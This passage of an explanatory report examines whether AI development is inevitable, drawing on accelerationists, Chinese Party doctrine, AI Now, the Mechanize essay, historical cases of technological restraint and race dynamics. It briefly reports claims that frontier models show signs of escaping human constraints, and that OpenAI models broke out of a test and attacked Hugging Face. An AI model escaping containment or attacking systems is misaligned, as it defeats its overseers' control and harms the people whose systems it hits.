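Left-wing accelerationists want the technology without the capitalism. In their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams called Land's faith in capitalist speed "myopic yet hypnotising". They argued that capitalism had begun to hold technology back, or "fetter" it in Marx's term, by producing slightly better gadgets when it could have been freeing people from work. They wanted the left to take over the existing infrastructure and put it to different uses.

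Land replied in 2017 that left-wing accelerationism was impossible, because anything that keeps speeding society up "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". This rules it out by definition. If a socialist government automated its factories and shared the proceeds, Land could still call the result capital, even though the people living there would have what Srnicek and Williams wanted.

In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Srnicek and Williams made full automation a political demand, together with a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. They demanded it because they didn't expect it to happen by itself. One reason is that low wages discourage automation. An employer won't replace a worker who earns $25,000 a year with a machine that costs $30,000 a year, but will if a new minimum wage raises the worker's pay to $35,000. On this view, the pace of automation depends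 partly on laws and unions, which is close to the opposite of saying it is inevitable.

Aaron Bastani, a co-founder of the British outlet Novara Media, relies more on technical trends. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) he argued that information, energy, labour and much else were becoming cheaper. He expected this to undermine capitalism, because it is hard to profit from something that costs almost nothing to produce. His model was the experience curve, a regular fall in cost as producers gain practice. The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by roughly 20% each time the world's total output has doubled, a rate that brings the price down to about 11% of the original after ten doublings.

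An experience curve, though, links cost to how much has been produced, not to time, so if factories stop making panels, the price stops falling. Even the most automatic part of Bastani's argument is therefore inevitable only if production continues. He did not think communism would follow automatically either. Cheap abundance could instead enrich a few owners, so he called for a mass electoral movement, free public services and more worker-owned firms.

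Some Chinese academics have similar hopes. In *Answering the Questions of the Age on AI Development*, Tang Shiqi (2026), a dean at Peking University, writes that AI will "perhaps" make possible the communist life Marx described, in which a person might hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and write criticism after dinner.

### Who on the left thinks AI is unstoppable?

The American political theorist Jodi Dean complains that "even people on the Left who should know better" now accept that AI is inevitable. In *The inevitability fetish* (2026), she writes that they ask only for slightly better terms, such as a basic income cheque and an AI agent to handle their email. She doesn't name any of them, and clear examples from Western countries are hard to find. Prominent figures on the Western left more often want to stop some part of the build-out. Senator Bernie Sanders called in December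 2025 for a moratorium on new data centres, and Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, discusses movements that try to "arrest and disassemble" digital infrastructure.

Dean may be thinking of people who plan for AI's effects without discussing whether anyone could prevent them. Someone who proposes a basic income for workers displaced by AI assumes that the displacement will happen, without necessarily believing that nobody could stop it.

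A clearer example comes from China. In September 2026, when several American company leaders were calling for slower development, Yu Yongjie wrote *The Most Frightening People Are Those Who Hold the "Deadly Weapon"* (Yu, 2026), a column for the Beijing Youth Daily, a newspaper of the Communist Youth League. Yu did not dismiss fears of an AI catastrophe but argued that they would not stop technology. He thought the useful question was whether society's superstructure matched its growing productive forces, terms from Marx's 1859 Preface. In his view, American companies control their government, while in China a strong state corrects any power that threatens the public's basic welfare.

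Yu says only that *anxiety* won't stop technology, not that nothing can. He also says that people choose the direction of research and decide whether to release a system that has behaved badly. If he is right that the Chinese state is strong enough to correct any dangerous power, it should also be able to stop a dangerous AI project.

### New quality productive forces

Yu's vocabulary is close to that of official policy. China's leader, Xi Jinping, introduced the term "new quality productive forces" in 2023 on a tour of Heilongjiang, a north-eastern province. He explained it to the Party's Political Bureau on 31 January 2024. In the official English text, *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority* (2024), Xi calls productive forces "the final cause of all social and political changes".

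The phrase comes from Engels, who looked for these final causes in changes to how people produce and exchange goods, which includes social arrangements such as wage labour as well as tools and skills. Xi mentions only the productive forces, so his version is nearer to Cohen's primacy thesis. He goes on to say that the relations of production must keep up with the forces.

Xi uses the term "new quality productive forces" to mean an advanced kind of productivity that comes mainly from innovation. It arises from technological breakthroughs, better ways of allocating resources and the upgrading of industry. It is marked by a large rise in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs. If a factory with the same staff and equally valuable equipment makes 120 cars a day instead of 100, its total factor productivity has risen by 20%.

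Xi did not mention AI in the speech, but later Party writers have applied the theory to it. In *What We Need More of as AI Grows Stronger*, an essay in the Party journal Red Flag Manuscripts, Yang (2026) describes AI as a new tool of production and says that historical materialists regard such tools as the objective measure of how far the productive forces have developed. He also quotes China's current five-year plan, which aims for a revolutionary leap in those forces.

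*Understanding New Quality Productive Forces and Accelerating Their Development* (2024), a commentary in the Party's main theoretical journal, Qiushi, states that the new forces "will inevitably lead to revolutionary changes in the relations of production". The changes it lists are new management methods, reforms to the economic and scientific systems, and better training and pay for skilled people, rather than the change in factory ownership that a reader of Marx might expect. The Party would carry out these changes and remain in charge afterward.

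The doctrine does not imply that the forces develop by themselves. Xi called for far-sighted planning in the same speech and complained about officials who clung to obsolete ideas. The Chinese cabinet's June 2025 *Report on the Development of New Quality Productive Forces*, published in translation by NPC Observer, calls their development "a major strategic decision made by the Party Central Committee", a decision that would be unnecessary if the development were going to happen anyway. Part of the motive is fear of falling behind. Qiushi's commentary recalls that earlier industrial revolutions allowed some countries to become world powers "in one leap".

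The doctrine gives Chinese officials a strong reason not to slow AI down, because if productive power is the basis of everything else, holding it back would do great harm. But the doctrine does not imply that they can't slow it down. The Chinese government banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, when the country had one of the largest mining industries in the world.

### A warning about human survival

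In mid-September 2026 Chinese officials rejected American talk of AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Two months later Qiushi printed a similar warning. Qing Yuan (2026), in *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

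Jacques Thibodeau (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers the journal article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Thibodeau cautions that some people may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

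Qing Yuan's article credits AI with creating new quality productive forces and recommends governing it faster, without asking anyone to slow down. It calls for better tools for detecting risks, firm safety limits and room for companies to experiment. Because the great powers distrust one another, it proposes that they begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. Zhong Yan (2026), in *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, had taken the same position on Qiushi's website in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He wrote that the answer was by no means to refuse to develop or use AI.

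Qing Yuan proposes that innovation and risk control advance together, but also says that countries often take years to negotiate a single global standard, while AI changes from day to day. Unless negotiators can become much faster, the two will keep pace only if AI development slows. Qing Yuan doesn't discuss that possibility, and ends the article by offering only two choices, suffering the technological revolution passively or going with its tide, and recommending the second.

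The Chinese official press sometimes prints the case for slowing down. In February 2026, China Daily interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". He argued that safety should be the top priority. The newspaper added that his views were not necessarily its own.

### Dean and AI Now on who benefits

Dean's main contribution is to separate three claims that people run together when they call AI inevitable, namely that nobody can stop it, that nobody should stop it, and that people should extend it as fast as they can. Like Borretti, she compares AI with death, in her case to show that these claims don't follow from one another. Nobody can stop death, but few people conclude that doctors should never try to postpone it, and it would be monstrous to want to spread it as quickly as possible.

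She also thinks the first idea is false. She thinks no technology had to take the form it did, and she doubts that graphics cards made for video games were bound to lead to the present race to build ever larger AI systems. She cites the supersonic airliner Concorde and the video recorder as technologies that rose and fell. These examples are evidence against the claim that AI must take a particular form, but weaker evidence against the claim that someone will eventually build a given capability. People stopped using video recorders, for example, because they had found better ways to record and watch films.

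Dean says so many people in the industry insist that AI is inevitable because it helps them raise money. Investors will pay for enormous data centres only if they believe the technology is coming, and without their money it would be less likely to come. Maréchal (2026) gives a recent example in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult*. When Elon Musk's company SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, a large part of its pitch was that the industry was about to create AI far beyond human ability. Maréchal adds that people now take it as settled that society can only adapt.

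A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. Drug companies profit from saying that their vaccines work, and many of them do. One of Dean's readers also objected that investors are only part of the explanation, because anyone can already download capable models for free, and a single programmer built OpenClaw, an AI agent that became hugely popular in early 2026. Like Dally's remark about the genie, this objection is sound for existing models but less persuasive for the next generation, which is far more expensive.

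Near the end of her essay, Dean suggests that technological determinism covers up an older belief that the strong will always use whatever power they can get. She thinks that when technology billionaires call AI inevitable, they mean that they can build it and intend to. If so, they are announcing a plan, which other people can oppose.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, makes a similar argument in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. It argues that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, gives the industry's current direction a "veneer of inevitability", and that the promise of AGI is then used to excuse almost any harm or expense. It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who defended data centres' energy use on the grounds that AI had a better chance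 of solving climate change than people did.

According to AI Now, the supposed inevitability of AI also gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands". Yet it finds that the US government, under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, has used public investment, executive powers and a decision not to regulate to push American companies ahead. This is the best evidence in the report, because if AI's pace depends partly on what the government does for it, the government could slow it by doing less.

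AI Now also argues that AGI may not be close. It cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce it. AI has improved so much since then that the survey is now weaker evidence. The report's historical example is stronger. In the 1980s the US government, worried about Japan, spent about $1 billion on a programme to create machine intelligence for the armed forces, which AI Now describes as a failure. One of its goals was a self-driving vehicle. Such vehicles now carry paying passengers, but they arrived about thirty years later than people who expected them within a decade had predicted.

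### Determinism in three manifestos

*The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, bases its findings about predetermined futures on one manifesto-like text for each of three groups. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, represents those who fear human extinction. Andreessen's manifesto represents the accelerationists. The 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who concentrate on the harm AI already does.

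They compared the writers' hopes or fears for the future, their views of the present social order, the role they give to science and technology, and how much power they think people have over AI. On the last point, they concluded that all three texts present the future as predetermined unless people adopt the remedy each text proposes. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments together halt or strictly limit the most dangerous AI development. Andreessen expects prosperity if governments leave markets alone, and DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless the affected communities gain power over it.

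MIRI's warning contains the word "unless", so it is no more fatalistic than a doctor's warning that a patient will die without an operation. DAIR is even less fatalistic, since Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves report that it rejects determinism and defends people's right not to build harmful systems. All three texts can reasonably be criticized for holding that only one remedy will work, but this is different from holding that nothing will.

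The sample is also only three texts, which can't show what whole movements believe. Andreessen is an individual investor, and many accelerationists may not fully accept his manifesto. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge this limit, calling their study a snapshot. They also cite a 2022 study that drew on more evidence, in which Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach found that the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable, even though their plans for it differed.

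| Position | What they call inevitable | What they think drives AI | What they want people to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | The runaway growth of capital and technology | Feedback between commerce and industry | Go along with it |
| Andreessen | Progress in the long run, where markets are free | Markets and inventors | Build, and resist regulation |
| Effective accelerationists | The growth of intelligence and energy use | Physics, working through markets | Speed it up |
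| Srnicek and Williams | Nothing | Political choices, including wage policy | Demand full automation and a basic income |
| Bastani | Falling costs, but not communism | Practice in production, and competition | Win elections and share the gains |
| Yu | That fear alone won't stop technology | Private capital, in the West | Rely on a strong state |
| Xi and Qiushi (2024) | Social change once productive forces advance | Innovation, with Party planning | Innovate, and reform institutions to fit |
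| Qing Yuan | A technological "tide", though not in so many words | Technology that improves itself | Keep developing AI, and govern it faster |
| Dean | Nothing | The pursuit of wealth and power | Stop repeating the claim |
| AI Now | Nothing | Companies, with government help | Contest the industry's direction |

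## Can a technology this useful be held back?

Andreessen, Bastani and the Chinese Communist Party's theorists all accept that politics can have some influence on the pace of AI. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, think it has much less. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. They say people can put barriers in its way, but "these actions will only delay the inevitable". They expect AI to take over virtually every job whatever anyone decides, and think the only real choice is whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it.

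Theirs is the fullest recent argument that AI is inevitable. It has roughly five premises:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, which limits the order in which people can make them.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, several people often invent the same thing independently.
3. Societies that have had no contact with one another end up with similar technologies and institutions.
4. If a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide, somebody will build it despite any attempt to prevent this.
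5. AI that can do entire jobs without human help is a technology of that kind.

None of the five premises gives a date for full automation. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and deny only that people can give it up altogether. Someone could therefore accept all five premises and still expect full automation to be decades away.

### What has to come first

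Nobody could have built a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call the web of such dependencies the "tech tree", and they say that people discover it rather than design it. That is hard to dispute, but as Drago writes in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." Many inventions are within reach at any time, and people have to choose which to work on.

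Drago's best example is solar power. For decades it cost far more than power from coal, but governments worried about the climate subsidised it, and panels became cheaper as factories made more of them. Drago wants people to influence the timing of technologies in the same way with AI, by developing protective ones before dangerous ones, a strategy known as differential technological development. The example shows that people can make a technology arrive sooner, though solar power might well have become cheap eventually without the subsidies.

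The essay also claims that once the prerequisites are in place, "invention follows quickly". Its example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, about two years after enough computing power became available. But many inventions have taken longer. Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. The delay happened even though penicillin offered an enormous and almost immediate benefit and nobody was trying to stop it.

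Maas (2022), in *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint, and lessons for AI*, gives a more extreme case. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up the work, in 1733. Maas also suggests that AI based on neural networks may have come decades late, because early funding and hardware favoured programs that followed hand-written rules. These delays show that economic pressure can be much weaker than the image of a roaring stream suggests, though all of them ended, so they don't refute the claim that someone eventually builds what is useful.

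### Several inventors at once

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of extracting aluminium with electricity. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Barnett and colleagues give the telephone as another example and quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that independent multiple discovery was "the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one" in science.

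Cases like these are good evidence that most individual inventors are replaceable. They are much weaker evidence about what a government could do, because a law can affect all the inventors at once. Suppose five teams each have an independent 50% chance of making the same invention within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If one team gives up, the chance falls only to 94%. But if a law cuts every team's chance to 5%, the chance that anyone succeeds falls to 23%.

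A list of multiple discoveries is also one-sided, since it can include only things that people discovered. And inventors usually need backers. Whittle let his jet engine patent lapse in 1935 because he couldn't afford the £5 renewal fee and the British Air Ministry wouldn't pay it. If von Ohain's employer had been equally uninterested, the jet engine might have arrived years later, and nobody would now cite it as an invention whose time had come.

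### Carts and toys in ancient Mexico

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, cities built on a grid, a monarch, a nobility and tax collectors. Aztec civilisation had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues infer from this that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies with the same problems will find it.

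They include the wheel among the things that separate civilisations invented. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago doubts this, because people can push wheelbarrows and the Incas used llamas as pack animals. Steep ground may be part of the reason. If so, the most efficient solution depends on local conditions, and societies with similar problems need not converge on the same one.

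Some of the similarities aren't evidence of independent invention either. The Spanish used zero because Europeans had learned about it from India by way of the Arab world. Even real convergence can be very slow: people in Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BC, and people in Mesoamerica began more than two thousand years later. Such convergence supports a claim about what societies tend to do in the very long run, but it doesn't help predict whether they will do something this century.

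### Competition as a mechanism

Convergence is more convincing if something drives it. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that military and economic competition does. He thought scholars had dismissed technological determinism because they studied inventions at close range. A historian of the bicycle finds inventors with competing visions and many dead ends, while someone who compares whole millennia finds ever faster transport and ever taller buildings. Dafoe argued that both can be right, because people's choices matter most at small scales and competition at large ones.

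In 2025 Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, explained his view on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He began with two milder ideas that are often mistaken for determinism. "Technological politics" means building political aims into things, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards that helped cavalry put down riots. "Technological momentum" means that a system becomes hard to change once people have built their lives around it, like American suburbs that depend on cars. In both cases people had a choice at the start.

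The mechanism he proposes is harder to escape. He accepts the image of technology as an open door, but adds that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Most groups can ignore a new tool at first, but if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must eventually copy that group or lose resources to it, even if nobody wants the result. There is evidence that the typical person's health got worse after the agricultural revolution, yet farming spread across most of the world, partly because farmers could feed larger populations than hunters. Carling explains the spread of capitalism in much the same way.

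The mechanism operates only when competitors are in contact, the advantage is large, and nothing suppresses the competition. Japan illustrates this. Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, which many historians would describe as tight control rather than a complete ban. The shoguns could maintain it because they had defeated their rivals at home and kept most foreigners out. Competition made their position untenable after American warships arrived in 1853, but by then ten generations of Japanese had lived under the restrictions.

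How long a country can hold out against AI depends on how fast its rivals pull ahead. If two economies start out equal and one grows at 2% a year while the other grows at 5%, the second will be twice as large after about 25 years. If AI raised the faster rate to 20%, that would take less than five years. Barnett and colleagues expect growth to speed up a great deal, so they expect any nation that refuses AI to fall behind quickly. If growth speeds up less than they think, governments will have more time.

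Dafoe still thinks that in pivotal moments a lot depends on the ideas and character of a few people, and he joined DeepMind partly to advise some of them. He studies what can't be changed so that people don't waste effort on it.

### Replies from other determinists

A self-described technological determinist wrote a reply to the Mechanize essay. This critic agrees that the way people produce things shapes their culture and politics, but argues that such pressures can be resisted for a long time. Some of the world's water has stayed in glaciers for a million years instead of flowing to the sea, and the Amish still farm with horses in the middle of the richest economy in the world. Even when an outcome is inevitable, how it comes about matters. Britain was probably bound to lose its empire, but Canada became independent gradually and peacefully, while India's independence came with a partition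 that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

The same critic fears full automation *because* of determinism. If governments treat people well partly because they need people's labor, they may stop when machines do the work instead.

Another reply used the language of historical materialism. Its writer accepted that automation is inevitable, because people will always look for better ways to meet their needs, but thought the question of who will own the machines and benefit from them was still open. In Cohen's terms, this amounts to accepting the development thesis without the primacy thesis.

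A third critic hoped that humanity would get better at acting together, and so learn to choose its technologies deliberately. A sceptic replied that this might take 100 to 500 years, while the problem must be solved in 10 to 50. The sceptic is probably right that nobody should wait for humanity to improve in this way, but governments have restrained several technologies with the institutions they already have.

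### Can anything count against the claim?

Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent exceptions. They say that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas work about as well, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Drago objects that this makes their thesis unfalsifiable, because whether a technology counts as decisive then depends only on whether people build it.

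This is a real danger, but the essay does set a standard that a technology could fail to meet: the advantage has to be quick, overwhelming and impossible to get in another way. Someone could apply that standard to a technology before looking up whether anybody built it. However, the essay contains no case judged this way, and its examples all come from people who already knew the outcome.

Hindsight distorts the evidence in other ways too. Maas argues that people remember weapons and failed treaties, and forget proposals that nobody carried out. When a state abandons a project, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked. The physicist Edward Teller once planned a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Such a weapon may well have been pointless, but people said much the same about many weapons that governments did build.

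The research group AI Impacts has tried to collect cases more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. The group has investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists weapons and human genetic engineering as plausible cases that the group hasn't yet examined.

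### Five attempts at restraint

**Nuclear weapons** are the essay's own test case because nothing else is nearly as powerful. The United States built the first ones in 1945, and nine countries have them today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to make them. Maas reports that states have undertaken or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990.

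Many of these countries had a partial substitute for nuclear weapons, since the United States had promised to defend them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, inspectors visit reactors and enrichment plants, which are large and hard to hide. Even so, Iraq concealed a weapons programme until 1991, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. This history supports the claim that somebody will build a decisive weapon, but it counts against the claim that competition then forces everyone else to build one, because Japan, Germany and Canada have been rich and fairly safe without nuclear weapons.

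**Biological weapons** have a worse record on compliance. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons came into force in 1975 but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

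The United States still kept to its decision. That was easier because germs are slow and unpredictable, may infect the side that uses them, and add little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons. Grace lists biological weapons among the valuable technologies that people have slowed down, but she acknowledges that they may not be very useful.

**Human cloning** looked close after scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep in 1996. Dozens of countries banned it, and 30 years later nobody has shown that a cloned person exists, although in 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method. A secret clone would be hard to find, so the risk of detection can't be what mainly deters people. Doctors who tried it would risk their careers. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of human babies, a different procedure,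 other scientists condemned him and a court sent him to prison.

Barnett and colleagues reply that one generation is too short to judge, since the children from even a successful cloning programme would first have to grow up. That is fair, but some readers of the essay thought the advantage could be immense, because a country could clone its greatest scientists. One of them added that a one-generation delay is what many people would like for advanced AI.

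Some countries gave up nuclear power despite its clear economic value. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Germany decided in 2011 to shut down its reactors and closed the last in 2023. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that such restrictions sometimes result in the loss of tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. It also estimates that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build.

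The restrictions also became harder to reverse because builders got less practice after about 1970. Practice makes reactors cheaper to build, as it did solar panels, and with less of it nuclear power remained expensive compared with the alternatives. AI Impacts notes that limits on using a technology can slow its development this way even when nobody restricts research. But the essay is right about substitutes. Italy could burn gas and import electricity from France, which kept its own reactors.

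**Strong encryption** is the essay's best example of a failed attempt to hold back a technology. The US government treated it as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that lets anyone send messages that governments can't easily read, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls but let officials listen in. Few people wanted it, and the government had dropped the plan by 1996.

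The essay says that these efforts collapsed "within five years" and that officials prosecuted developers. That is roughly right for the Clipper chip. But investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years without charging him, and the government didn't lift most of the export controls until January 2000. In the meantime, American companies sold foreigners web browsers with deliberately weak encryption. Even the least successful of the five attempts slowed the technology's use for most of a decade.

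| Technology | Advantage | Substitute | Could others detect a breach? | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large and immediate | Partial: a nuclear-armed ally | Usually | Most capable states have abstained since 1970, but nine have them |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Rarely | Over 50 years in the US; the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
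| Human cloning | Uncertain and slow | Ordinary reproduction, fertility treatment | With difficulty | 30 years so far |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Coal, gas, imports, later renewables | Easily | Over 35 years in Italy; France never stopped |
| Strong encryption | Large and immediate | None | Hardly ever | Under ten years after PGP |

Five cases are too few to give a rate of success, and this report includes them partly because the essay and its critics argue about them. They still fit the essay's claim that restraint is easier when a technology has substitutes. Detection also matters, though the essay hardly discusses it. Nuclear weapons and encryption both offered large, immediate advantages, but nuclear weapons require industrial plants that inspectors can visit, while encryption software is a file that anyone can copy.

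### Is AI more like enriched uranium or like PGP?

Barnett and colleagues argue that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that helps them. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, but a company could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. The same reasoning applies to almost any job, so a country that refused full automation would give up a great deal.

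Grace questions whether the advantage is real for the most powerful systems. If a machine is likely to destroy its makers along with everyone else, it has no value to them, so they have no economic incentive to build it. But she accepts that people may build it by mistake, or because they would enjoy the benefits long before they suffered the harm. How tempting it is to build such a machine depends on what developers believe about the risk, and they disagree.

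Drago thinks there are substitutes, such as assistants that work for one person and specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2025 he could say that AI agents were less useful than tools that help people work. That is no longer a safe assumption, since agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. In the long run, the cleaning argument is probably right about most work where customers care only about the result. But a substitute doesn't have to be as good as the original. Germany accepted a worse deal on electricity because its voters disliked the risks of nuclear power.

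In one respect, AI is harder to hold back than any technology AI Impacts studied, because companies can charge for what their models do. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, for example, was cleaner air, which no company could sell. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who stood to gain the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. A comment on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that AI developers can train and release a model within a year and perhaps recover the cost a few years later, so politicians would have to turn down money that would arrive soon.

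It is unclear whether governments could detect the training of a dangerous model. AI Impacts warns that a data centre training one may look much like a data centre updating a search engine. Carlsmith is more hopeful in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, because the most advanced AI needs very large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which governments could use to limit it. Nobody can recall a model that a company has already released for download, just as nobody could recall the encryption software PGP. But making a new frontier model takes a huge and conspicuous industrial effort, as enriching uranium does. That effort will shrink if better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, so a policy based on chips might hold AI back for years rather than decades.

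An agreement to hold back AI might have to work better than the nuclear treaty has. Two nuclear power stations are about twice as risky as one, so a partial ban removes part of the risk. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, keeping the technology away from 30 countries out of 40 would not be enough.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that it is much easier to prevent an innovation than to stop an existing one from spreading. Once a design exists, people know that it works and what they could gain from it. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since states failed to prevent their invention but then did fairly well at limiting their spread. But the first builders were at war and feared that Germany would get there before them. Governments that want to stop an AI system before anyone builds it have no comparable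 reason to go ahead, though they could convince themselves that they do.

### Which kinds of inevitability the evidence supports

History gives reasonable support to the claim that someone will eventually build a useful technology. Writing, penicillin and jet engines were all developed in the end, and no state has made the world forget how to make nuclear weapons. But "eventually" covers a wide range of timescales, and human cloning may prove possible but never be done.

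This history doesn't support any particular date for full automation. Long delays have happened by accident, and the Mechanize essay gives no way to tell whether full automation will take ten years or a hundred.

The claim that AI must take a particular form is slightly stronger, because competition will favour machines that work alone if they really are far more productive. But the examples of convergence are about what a technology does and don't show who must own it. Countries have run much the same kinds of nuclear reactor under both state monopolies and private companies.

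Taken literally, the claim that no policy could delay AI is false. Governments delayed or limited four of the five technologies for at least a generation in some countries, and slowed the fifth for several years. Barnett and colleagues don't deny that delay is possible, but they treat it as unimportant. Grace thinks people who worry about AI often make this mistake, counting a delay as zero if it can't last for ever. One reader of the essay remarked that a car doing 60 miles an hour will stop eventually, but the passengers care whether the driver brakes or hits a wall.

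Barnett himself has given a reason to care about timing. Drago quotes Barnett's published 2025 estimate of a one in three chance that, within 20 years, wages will fall below what a person needs to live on. Barnett expects most people to live well anyway, on welfare, investments and charity. If wages do fall that far, a country that had ten more years to set up those payments could be a much better place to live through automation than one that had to improvise them.

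The evidence is mixed on whether one actor's decision to abstain makes any difference. Multiple discovery suggests that AI will usually arrive at about the same time even if one lab drops out, and this is the best-supported part of the replaceability argument. But each country that decided against nuclear weapons also gave its neighbours one less reason to want them. Sweden's decision in the late 1960s did not reduce the American or Soviet arsenals, but it probably made it easier for Norway, Denmark and Finland to do without their own.

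## When believing in a race creates one

One country's restraint can reassure its neighbours, but the belief that a rival is bound to race can start a race. If two rivals each believe this of the other, each has a reason to race that it wouldn't otherwise have, and whoever predicted the race will seem to have been right.

### A rumour about a bank

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a bank that is sound until a rumour spreads in 1932 that it can't repay its depositors. Depositors who believe the rumour queue for their money, others see the queue and join it, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes the belief true. Afterwards, whoever started the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof. Merton also imagined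 two nations that believe war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) counts a belief as a self-fulfilling prophecy only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and if at least some of the people involved don't realize this and think their belief simply reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but that isn't a self-fulfilling prophecy by his definition, since everyone knows why they do it.

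Some inevitability claims can fulfil themselves. If legislators believe that no policy could delay AI, they won't pass one, and AI will arrive undelayed. A lab's belief that its rival will race can also help to cause the race. But whether someone eventually builds a useful technology hardly depends on who believes it will happen.

Lab leaders often say openly that they race because others do. That makes them more like British drivers, who keep left because others do, than Merton's depositors, who didn't realize their own withdrawals were ruining the bank. This is mildly encouraging, because drivers can all switch at once, as they did in Sweden one morning in 1967 when the government told everyone to move from the left to the right. But a government makes the mistake Biggs describes if it thinks its rival is racing out of ambition when the rival is reacting to that government.

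The evidence on bank runs suggests that a race that seems to result from a belief might have happened anyway. Biggs found that runs forced some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, but found little evidence that they often ruined solvent ones. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the banks that failed had mostly been weaker beforehand.

### How much confidence does pacing need?

Suppose two frontier labs each have to choose between pacing and racing without knowing what the other will do. These invented numbers show how good each result is for the lab that is choosing:

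| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab paces | 10 | 0 |
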